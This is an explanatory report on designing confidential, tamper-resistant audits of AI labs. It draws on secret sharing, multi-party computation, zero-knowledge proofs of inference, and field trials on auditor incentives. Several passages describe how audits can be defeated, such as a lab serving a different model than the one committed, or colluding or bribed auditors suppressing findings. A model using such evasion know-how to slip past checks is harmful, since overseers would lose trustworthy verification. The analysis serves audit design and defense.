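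Cryptocurrency firms use threshold schemes to protect large sums, and their losses show how these schemes can fail. The Ronin network, which carried payments for an online game, required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. In March 2022 an attacker obtained five and took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-linked token. Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that four of those keys were held by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, and that the attack compromised one of its employees. A thief who got inside Sky Mavis therefore needed only one more key. Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis would raise the requirement to eight of nine keys, which makes theft harder, but two lost keys would then freeze the money.

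In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit without needing to steal the signers' keys. Communications of the ACM notes that this was called the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Bybit required at least three signers to approve each transfer, but they all used the same outside platform to see what they were approving (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recounts that the attackers tricked one of the platform's developers and took over his workstation. They then altered what the signers saw, and the signers approved the transfer. Five honest auditors who read their results on a dashboard that Alder runs could be deceived in the same way.

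### Suppressing a finding and blocking an audit

Requiring several auditors to act together helps protect a secret, but it also makes a bad finding easier to suppress. In the earlier example of five auditors who each have a 20% chance of staying silent, a finding that any one of them may publish stays hidden 0.03% of the time. If publication takes three signatures, the chance rises to 5.8%. If it takes all five, the chance is 67%, compared with 20% for a single auditor. Adding a 1% chance that a shared influence silences all five, such as a funder none of them dares to offend, raises the lowest figure from 0.03% to about 1%.

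An audit can let any single auditor announce a verdict without giving every auditor the secret, by setting a different threshold for each. A prompt that defeats Alder's filter could stay under 3-of-5 sharing, while each auditor sees the test results and may announce alone that the filter failed. The public would then be warned without learning the prompt. Letting auditors announce alone also produces more false alarms. If each auditor has a 5% chance of raising one by mistake or out of malice, 22.6% of audits of sound models will produce at least one. A single alarm might therefore trigger an independent re-test, and the release would halt only if the re-test confirmed the failure.

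Auditors can also stop an audit by refusing to take part. Shamir warned that each member's veto can "paralyze the activities of the group". The International Association for Cryptologic Research was blocked in a similar way in 2025, when one of the three trustees who each held part of the key to its online election lost his part, and nobody could count the votes. In a statement circulated by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*, the association explains that it had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association decided to vote again with a 2-of-3 rule. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of failing, that change cuts the risk of a blocked count from 14.3% to 0.7%, but any two trustees can now read the votes together.

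A deliberate refusal is a worse problem than a lost key. To prevent a verdict, Alder must bribe only one auditor under a 5-of-5 rule, but three under a 3-of-5 rule. What happens when there is no verdict matters as much as the threshold. If the release goes ahead anyway, Alder gains from every refusal. If a missing verdict counts as a failed audit, Alder has no reason to cause one, but an auditor can threaten to block the release unless Alder meets its demands.

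### Computing a result without showing the inputs

Secret sharing keeps information hidden, but an audit has to use it. Multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let several parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) defines a protocol as secure if a cheating party can do no more damage in the real world than in an imaginary one where an incorruptible outsider collects everyone's inputs, does the calculation and hands back the answers.

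Suppose Alder and two rival labs, Elm and Fir, want to publish their total number of security breaches without revealing their individual counts, which are 2, 5 and 1. Each lab hides its count in a straight line with a random slope, then keeps one point on the line and gives each of the other two labs a different one. The labs again keep only remainders after division by 17.

| | Alder receives | Elm receives | Fir receives |
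|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's line, 2 + 3*x* | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Elm's line, 5 + 7*x* | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Fir's line, 1 + 4*x* | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Column total | 5 | 2 | 16 |

Each lab adds up its own column and announces only the total. The three totals lie on the line 8 + 14*x*, the sum of the original lines. Any two totals determine this line, so everyone learns that there were eight breaches (for example, 2 × 5 − 2 = 8). Before the totals are announced, each lab has seen only one point on each rival's line, which reveals nothing about that rival's count.

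MPC has worked in practice. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used it to calculate pay statistics for 166,705 employees of 114 companies that would not hand over their raw data. Lindell reports that the gender pay gap was larger than official estimates had suggested. Running a large AI model inside such a protocol takes far more computation than adding up payrolls.

### How many cheats a protocol can survive

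Cheats can be passive, following the protocol but pooling what they see, or active, sending false messages. In *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988) proved that *n* parties can compute any function with perfect privacy against fewer than *n*/2 passive cheats or fewer than *n*/3 active ones. They also proved that each limit is the highest possible for some functions.

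The *n*/2 limit comes from multiplication. To keep *t* cheats from learning anything, the parties use curves of degree *t*. Adding two shared numbers doesn't change the degree, but multiplying them produces a curve of degree 2*t*. Determining that curve takes 2*t* + 1 points, so there must be at least 2*t* + 1 parties.

Active cheats can also hand in false shares. If up to *t* of the *n* shares are false, the true curve still matches at least *n* − *t* of them. Any other curve of degree *t* that matched as many would agree with the true one on at least *n* − 2*t* points. Two different curves of degree *t* can agree on at most *t* points, so no such curve exists when *n* − 2*t* > *t*, or *t* < *n*/3. The honest parties can then find the true curve and ignore the false shares.

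Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* raised the limit for active cheats to *n*/2 without unproven assumptions. The parties need a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message, even from a cheat. A public notice board might serve this purpose for auditors.

| Guarantee | Limit on active cheats | With five auditors | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
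| Perfect privacy and a correct result that cheats can't block | Fewer than *n*/3 | 1 | Private lines between all pairs; messages arrive on time |
| The same, with a negligible chance of error | Fewer than *n*/2 | 2 | As above, plus a broadcast channel |
| Privacy and no false result, but cheats can stop the protocol ("security with abort") | Up to *n* − 1 | 4 | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve |

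With only three auditors, the perfect guarantee tolerates no active cheat at all, and the broadcast version tolerates one.

### Quitting early

Security with abort still lets cheats receive the result and then stop the protocol before anyone else receives it. Cryptographers call a protocol fair if cheats get their results only when honest parties also get theirs. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that without an honest majority no protocol can guarantee fairness for every task. His example is a coin flip between two parties who exchange messages, which Alder and a regulator might use to decide which of two models gets a surprise inspection.

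At every stage of the exchange, each side has a fallback, the result it would announce if the other side stopped responding. Before any messages pass, the two fallbacks are unrelated and agree only by chance, but by the end they must agree. The agreement must therefore increase at some step, where one side can work out its new fallback while the other still has an old one. A cheat who dislikes its new fallback can stop there. If honest parties always agree at the end of *r* rounds, Cleve's bound implies that some cheat can shift the odds by at least 1/(8*r* + 2). With ten rounds, that turns a 50% chance into at least 51.2%. More rounds reduce the guaranteed bias but never remove it. Cleve extended the proof to larger groups by treating each half of the group as one party.

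Captured auditors who make up half of a panel might see that Alder has failed and crash the computation before the regulator learns the verdict. This is not tolerable in the way that a small bias in a lottery is. Cleve's result doesn't rule out fairness for every kind of verdict, though. In *Revisiting Fairness in MPC*, Dachman-Soled notes that fair protocols without an honest majority already existed for AND and OR, and extends the list to some other functions that depend only on how many parties say yes. A rule that Alder may release its model only if every auditor approves is an AND function.

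### Commitments, proofs and public checks

To stop Alder from changing its account after the audit begins, the auditors can ask for a commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. Alder adds a long random number to the file and runs both through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. It then publishes the fingerprint. Other people can't recover the file from it, and Alder can't find a different file that matches. Without the random number, anyone could uncover a short secret, such as a breach count, by hashing every plausible value and seeing which one matches.

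A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Alder's five auditors suspect that their shares of the records key are junk, meaning that they don't lie on one parabola. The auditors could check by comparing shares, but that would expose the key. Ben-Or and colleagues describe a way to check without exposing it, simplified here. Alder draws a second, random parabola as a mask, say 9 + 2*x* + 5*x*², and gives each auditor a share of that too. The auditors then pick a random number, say 3, and Alder must publish the original parabola plus three times the mask, which comes to 16 + 10*x* + *x*². Auditor 1 holds 13 and 16, and 13 + 3 × 16 leaves the remainder 10. The published parabola also gives 10 at *x* = 1, so the check passes. The published parabola doesn't reveal the key, because the mask was random. If the original shares were junk, Alder could pass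 for at most one choice of the auditors' number, so its chance of passing would be at most 1 in 16 here and negligible with a realistic prime.

In principle, the same approach covers much larger statements, such as the claim that a committed model scored below an agreed danger level on an agreed test. Physicists have also adapted it for checking nuclear warheads.

Baum, Damgård and Orlandi (2014), in *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation*, designed a protocol that lets anyone with the transcript check the result, even if every server that ran the computation cheated. The main phase of the computation takes roughly twice as much work as in the protocol they started from. The design doesn't protect the secrets if all the servers collude, because they can still pool their shares and read the inputs. Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues (2022), in *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party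 Computation*, also aim to let outsiders identify who cheated and to stop cheaters from blocking the result. By Cleve's theorem, the protection against blocking can't hold for every calculation unless enough of the parties are honest.

Shamir's scheme is secure against unlimited computing power, but hash commitments, most zero-knowledge proofs and the encryption that carries shares over the internet depend on problems assumed to be too hard to solve in practice. That assumption is less safe than it used to be. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the company's own model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods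 and say that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. An audit that relies on encryption should use those standards, because a thief can store an encrypted file today and open it once the cipher is broken. The labs under audit may also learn of a break before their auditors do, which is a reason to prefer security that doesn't depend on hard problems, like that of Shamir's scheme, where it is available.

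### Auditors who follow their incentives

The limits above assume that each party is either honest or a cheat. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume instead that everyone is selfish. Each party wants to learn the secret and, after that, wants as few others as possible to learn it. Shamir's scheme then fails. If the shares revealed by others are exactly one short of the threshold, a party that withholds its own share learns the secret while those others don't. In every other case, withholding leaves it no worse off, so nobody reveals anything. Any protocol with a known last round fails for the same reason, because nobody will help in that round, so nobody has a reason to help in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

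Halpern and Teague's solution hides which round will reveal the secret. With three parties, each tosses a coin every round and should send its share only on heads. A party that holds back has a 1 in 4 chance that the other two are sending, in which case it alone learns the secret. Otherwise the others catch it and stop, and nobody learns anything. If learning nothing is worth zero, a party gains by cheating only if it values learning the secret alone more than four times as much as sharing it. The parties can lower the chance of heads to deter stronger temptations, but the scheme then takes many more rounds. This version has a flaw, since if exactly two parties toss heads, only the party with tails learns the secret. Halpern and Teague fix this by letting the three learn whether the number of heads is odd, without seeing one another's coins. Those with heads then send their shares only if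 it is. No such scheme works for two parties who need each other's share.

*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates these assumptions with heirs who each hold a share of the location of a buried pot of gold. Rival labs pooling information about attacks might behave like the heirs, but auditors probably wouldn't. An honest auditor wants others to learn of a dangerous finding. An auditor that Alder has paid for silence wants nobody to learn of it, so the risk of not learning the secret wouldn't change what it does.

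Deterring cheating with penalties suits auditors better. Under what cryptographers call covert security, a protocol catches a cheat with a probability that its designers choose. *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, by Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, studies versions that also produce a certificate outsiders can use to confirm that someone cheated. As with back-checks, a lower chance of detection calls for a larger penalty. But a cheat who escapes detection may get everything, including an honest party's input. That risk might be acceptable for a confidential test score, but not for model weights, which nobody can take back once they leak.

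### What the theorems leave open

These methods cannot ensure that a party enters true information. In Lindell's example, two people compare salaries by MPC, and either can win by entering an enormous number. Alder could likewise commit to a safer version of its model, prove every statement about it correctly, and serve customers a different one. Lindell suggests accepting only inputs with a valid digital signature, but that helps only if somebody other than Alder can vouch for the model file. Auditors could compare the committed model's answers with those of the public service, or ask for evidence from secure enclaves on the machines that run the service.

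The result may also reveal a secret. Two people who compute their average salary can each work out what the other earns. In the example of the three labs, Alder and Elm can add their own counts, subtract them from the published total and learn that Fir had one breach, however well the protocol hid Fir's count. Yes-or-no answers reveal less, but a thousand of them together can carry about 125 characters of text. That is far too little for a file of weights but could be enough for a prompt that defeats a filter.

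A proof that Alder's model passed the agreed test is also no evidence that the test was good. If the questions miss the dangerous ability, the verdict can be wrong even when every calculation is correct. For the same reason, these methods do little against capture. A captured auditor follows the protocol exactly and sincerely enters a lenient judgement, so it meets the theorems' definition of an honest party. If three of five auditors are lenient in the same way, the majority verdict will be too.

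Coalitions above the threshold are even harder to deal with because they can act without leaving a trace. Three auditors with shares of Alder's key can meet in private and reconstruct it, leaving their shares unchanged. The other two could find out only if somebody used the key where Alder could see it or one of the three confessed.

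## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

Changing who hires and pays an auditor can sometimes make the auditor record true readings, which no protocol can do. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial on 473 industrial plants that compared auditors' readings with the plants' actual air and water pollution.

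### The Gujarat trial

The Gujarat High Court made outside audits compulsory in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. The scheme had serious safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

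The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants also paid too little for many auditors to have taken all the required samples. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000.

For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues moved 233 of the plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each treated plant, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot by the same method. The colleges were certified for a different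 class of plant, so they never competed for work with the auditors they were checking.

In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of the trial the colleges also back-checked a sample of the untreated plants, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers measure false reporting under both systems.

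### False readings and real emissions

The readings for particulates, the dust that boilers send up a chimney, showed the clearest signs of fabrication. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the back-checks found 59% of plants over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

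| | Plant chooses and pays | Random auditor, pooled fee, back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| All pollutants: average gap between audit and back-check | 0.30 standard deviations too low | about 0.09 too low |

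The back-checks found widely scattered readings, so the bunching came from false reporting. If plants had spent just enough on filters to stay legal, or a captured regulator had set the limit where most plants already were, the true readings would have bunched too. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the audits did, so auditors were misreporting some clean plants as well as dirty ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a bare pass by default was cheaper than taking a sample. Some of the false reporting was therefore probably corner-cutting rather than a favour to the client.

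The new system cut false passes by about 80% with largely the same auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole trial, Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant it had been randomly assigned than at a plant that had hired it. These firms could measure pollution correctly and did so when the terms of the job rewarded it. This looks much more like tacit collusion than capture, since a captured auditor would have believed its own low figures at both kinds of plant.

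In a survey about six months after the last audits, emissions from treated plants were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from control plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191, and the legal limit is 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction in pollution as 28%.

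Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the control group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed because almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters.

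This happened because honest audit reports put only the dirtiest plants at high risk of a penalty. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases for plants just over the limit, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit.

### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks at the same plants on the same day, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each contributed. To find out, the researchers would have had to split the 473 plants among several combinations of the three, and each group would have been too small to give a clear answer.

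They also doubted that the parts would work separately. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their readings, they can keep the extra money or hand it back to the plant. If somebody checks the readings but the plant picks the auditor, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. Random assignment without a set fee could leave auditors with too little money to take the samples.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 American facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Bennett and colleagues argue that this pressure is strongest where rules restrict price competition, because leniency is then one of the few ways left to compete. A fixed audit fee might therefore make auditors more lenient if the client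 still chooses the auditor.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when the team was less trained, less experienced or all male, or when a member had audited the factory before. Neither study assigned inspectors at random. Drivers with dirty cars may seek out lenient garages, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in ways the data don't record. Still, the factory results suggest that changing who pays would leave a lot of variation between audit teams.

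The Gujarat data contain two hints about the effects of individual components. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but did not jump at the other plants. Audit firms recently back-checked at an untreated plant also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they expected more checks. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the main one, because the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonus and had few back-checks at untreated plants.

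The economic theory of collusion holds that an auditor's reward for honesty must match what silence is worth to the client, so it is puzzling that such a small bonus worked. The best and worst auditors' fees differed by only 17,500 rupees, about $350, and a plant that feared losing its electricity could easily have offered more. One possible explanation is that most plants had no such fear, because the regulator was lenient with moderate offenders, and so had little reason to pay extra for a false report. Under the old system, a cheap audit had included one at no extra charge. The threat of decertification may also have helped. Either way, the trial shows that modest incentives can correct routine misreporting, but it is much weaker evidence about a client with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

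### More audits by the same auditors

A regulator could also leave the auditors as they are and send them more often. Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. Some villages learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked public disgrace even though prosecutions were rare.

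To estimate what each road had really cost, Olken's team had engineers dig ten small pits in it to measure the sand, rock and gravel, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short roads to measure how much material is lost in honest construction. The gap between this estimate and the village's accounts was 27.7% of spending in villages without the guaranteed audit and 19.2% in villages with it. For the roads alone, this 8.5-point difference is of borderline statistical significance, and one way of analysing the data reduces it to about 5 points. The effect is steadier, at around 9 points, when smaller works such as drains and retaining walls are included.

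The auditors in Olken's Indonesian experiment came from a government agency that many people considered corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. But the villages neither chose nor paid them, and their scores for a village's administration correlated with the missing money that Olken's engineers found. The threat of the audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself, because villages that the auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

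A fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, partly because the problems auditors found were mostly in the paperwork. They found something wrong in 90% of the villages. Half the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly and 38% had broken the rules on tendering, but neither proves theft. Officials also switched to a benefit that the auditors didn't examine, by giving more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6%.

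In a separate report to the trial's funder, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), Duflo and colleagues (2013) described less encouraging results from a second experiment in Gujarat, which doubled government inspections from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary analysis. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any real penalty.

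Olken also tried to involve the villagers, which makes the trial a partial test of adding a public-interest group to an audit. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure had a significant effect on missing spending overall. Invitations did reduce the money missing from wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, and the comment forms helped when schools handed them out and village leaders couldn't steer them to their supporters. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that participation had a large effect in villages without an audit but none in villages with one. People may stop watching when they think a professional is doing it for them. If so, an AI audit with both an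 official auditor and a citizens' watchdog could get less from the watchdog than its designers expect.

### Immunity for one side of a bribe

Another approach is to give one party to a corrupt deal a reason to report it. In *Letting the briber go free*, Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014) tested this in a laboratory with students from three universities in Hyderabad, who played citizens and officials. The officials could demand "harassment bribes", which are bribes for something the citizen is already entitled to. In one version both sides were liable for a bribe, and in the other only the official was. According to an article by one of the researchers in ISBInsight, the Indian School of Business's research magazine, the share of citizens who reported a demand rose from 25% to 59% when citizens were immune, and the share of officials who asked for a bribe fell from 38% to 24%. Abbink and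 colleagues caution that the effect weakens when the citizen has little to gain by reporting or when the official can retaliate.

The AI case closest to this experiment is an auditor extorting a lab whose system is sound. With legal immunity, the lab could pay, keep the evidence and report the auditor. Immunity for the lab would do little against collusion, because a lab that had paid an auditor to hide a real flaw would expose the flaw by confessing. To deter collusion, immunity would have to go to the auditor, or to employees on either side who know about the deal. The experiment did not test that arrangement, and the warning about retaliation would apply strongly to it, because a lab can cut off an auditor's access or future work.

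### What governments adopted

Gujarat's pollution control board approved all three of the trial's main reforms in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and introduced only two, in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the third reform, back-checks, had still not started four years later. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of the existing auditors, may explain it. Without back-checks, the state lacks the one component that would show whether the other two are working, and the trial never measured how those two perform alone. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but left their own rules unchanged.

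India has since extended outside environmental audits to the whole country. In the Environment Audit Rules of August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment of auditors and bars them from auditing a business in which they have a financial interest. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which appears to let a company pick its own auditor. They leave fees to later guidelines, and they require the supervising agency to monitor auditors' performance but not to back-check a fixed share of audits. If an auditor and a government official submit conflicting reports, the official's prevails, so a captured official could overrule an honest auditor.

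Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. Debadityo Sinha of Vidhi Legal, a policy research group, told the outlet that the rules create an industry of auditors, and that the supervising agency "risks becoming pliant to industry or government pressures" unless it stays independent. In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, as the supervising agency. In late May the council was still saying that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

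### Applying the results to AI

A back-check in Gujarat was cheap and hard to dispute, because two people with the same equipment can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar numbers. Some AI audit results can be checked in a similar way. If Alder, the invented lab, keeps the exact version of the model that Birch tested, a second team can rerun an automated test or try the same filter-defeating prompt within hours. Judgements, such as whether a model's reasoning looks deceptive, are harder to repeat, and a conflicting back-check might show only that the question was hard.

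Gujarat's accuracy bonus would also need changing. It rewarded auditors for matching the back-checker, which makes sense when both measure the same quantity. But in a search for dangerous behaviour, the better auditor finds things that the other misses, so paying Birch to agree with a less skilled back-checker would teach it to leave out its most original findings. A better bonus would count as accurate any flaw Birch reported that others could reproduce, even if the back-checker had missed it. It would reduce Birch's pay only for missing flaws it should have caught or reporting flaws that nobody could reproduce.

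Back-checking a sample of AI audits adds less risk of a leak than repeating every audit. This advantage didn't matter in Gujarat, where there was no secret to steal. If any auditor with deep access has a 2% chance of leaking, a second full audit every time adds about 2 percentage points to the risk, while back-checking one audit in five adds about 0.4. Like Gujarat's engineering colleges, the checkers should have the skill to repeat the audits but should not compete for the work. They could be a university group or a government institute that takes no money from labs.

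Random assignment is harder to transfer. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of plants, and more firms volunteered than the trial could use. AI has a handful of leading labs and few auditors able to examine them. Suppose there are five auditors, and two have to stand aside because their staff recently worked at Alder. Each of the other three then has a one in three chance of being chosen. A lottery still stops Alder from hiring the most lenient of them, but Alder knows who they are and can be generous to all three in advance.

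Frequent lotteries also expose a company's secrets to more auditors. If Alder draws one of five auditors at random every year for six years, on average 3.7 different auditors will have seen inside the company by the end. With three-year terms, the average is 1.8. Terms of several years therefore look better for AI than an annual draw, despite the greater risk of capture. Duflo and colleagues likewise suggest assignments of more than a year where the client's business is complex.

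A central pool would remove the lab's control over the audit fee, but the lab could still offer the auditor other rewards, such as jobs or early access to models. The same-firm comparison in Gujarat also does not suggest that new incentives would change a captured auditor's reports.

Some of the warning signs from Gujarat would be easy to look for in AI audits. An audit that costs less than the tests it supposedly included is suspicious in any industry, so auditors could publish their fees and the staff time and computing power they used. Where a lab must stay below a numerical danger threshold, regulators could also check whether results bunch just under it. If one true reading in five fell just under the threshold, there would be less than a 0.1% chance that seven or more out of ten would. But a lab may also produce bunching by legitimately adjusting a model until it passes, and only back-checks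 can distinguish this from fabrication.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the board was willing to act on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off power or water to about one plant in ten. A lab that has volunteered for an audit faces no comparable penalty, so it might not change its conduct even if its auditors became more truthful.

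## Technical tests of audits that keep the model hidden

An auditor with good incentives can still leak a model by accident, for example by losing a laptop. Several research groups have therefore built audits in which the auditor never holds the model. Alder needs to keep its weights private, and Birch its test questions.

| Method | Hides the weights from Birch? | Hides the tests from Alder? | What both sides must trust |
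|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No, because Alder runs the model on them | The mathematics and the software |
| MPC | Yes | Yes | That too few of the computing parties collude |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip maker, and anyone who can touch the machine |
| Oblivious audit | Yes | Only which of the agreed questions count | The mathematics, and that the questions resemble real use |

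### Proofs about a hidden model

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, which covers the whole path from training data to audit result. The lab publishes fingerprints of its data and weights, then proves that honest training on that data produced those weights. The auditor sends a program, such as a search for a particular text in the data, and the lab proves that the program's output is correct. This proof also recomputes the fingerprint of the weights, so the lab can't train one model and run the audit on another. The auditor learns the output and the model's architecture but not its weights. ZKAudit doesn't detect training data that somebody tampered with before the lab published the data's fingerprint.

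Proofs about the training of language models are still small in scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a challenge of 512 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters. Large training runs process trillions of tokens, so a 512-token challenge covers very little of a run.

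Proving that a committed model gave a particular reply has become much faster. On ordinary processors it is slow even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. GPUs are far quicker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Another system, VerInf, needed more than 14 hours for 1,000 tokens of Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles the same model in seconds, though on different hardware. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a rival system the same month.

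| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens covered | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | 93,600 MB | 17.7 hours |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 | About 9 s | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |

FlashProve proves requests in batches, and its nine seconds is the average per request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at about 72 times ordinary inference, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Such overheads would be too expensive for every customer query but are affordable for an audit. At FlashProve's speed, a test of 10,000 multiple-choice questions,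 each 1,024 tokens long, would take about 26 hours on a single GPU.

FlashProve suits multiple-choice tests because, as Solberg points out, each proof checks only one generated token by default. Sable covers the entire reply, including the rule for when to stop, but it isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the model. About 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so two audits of 10,000 questions each would be enough to expose them. Neither system is close to covering an AI agent that works for hours, as Sable's longest test was 16,384 tokens.

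Both systems also prove statements about a modified model. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and one changed rounding can alter a word of the model's output and everything after it. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. FlashProve's version disagrees with the original about the most likely next token at 7% to 9% of positions, and Sable's at about 14%. An audit of the whole-number version is therefore only indirect evidence about the original. If the lab serves the whole-number version to its customers too, the proofs let an evaluator confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets, which Pogorelec points out evaluators can't do today.

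*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the original model and spot-checks its calculations. If a provider fakes half the work, each random check has a 50% chance of landing on a faked part, so 105 checks all miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that could retry 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. But the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that fakes slightly less than half the work on every reply. Lowering the tolerated share to a tenth raises the number of checks from 105 to 691 and multiplies the computation needed for proving by about 6.6. The prototype already needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is far quicker, committing to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, but each of its proofs contains some of the model's weights,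 so it suits closed models poorly.

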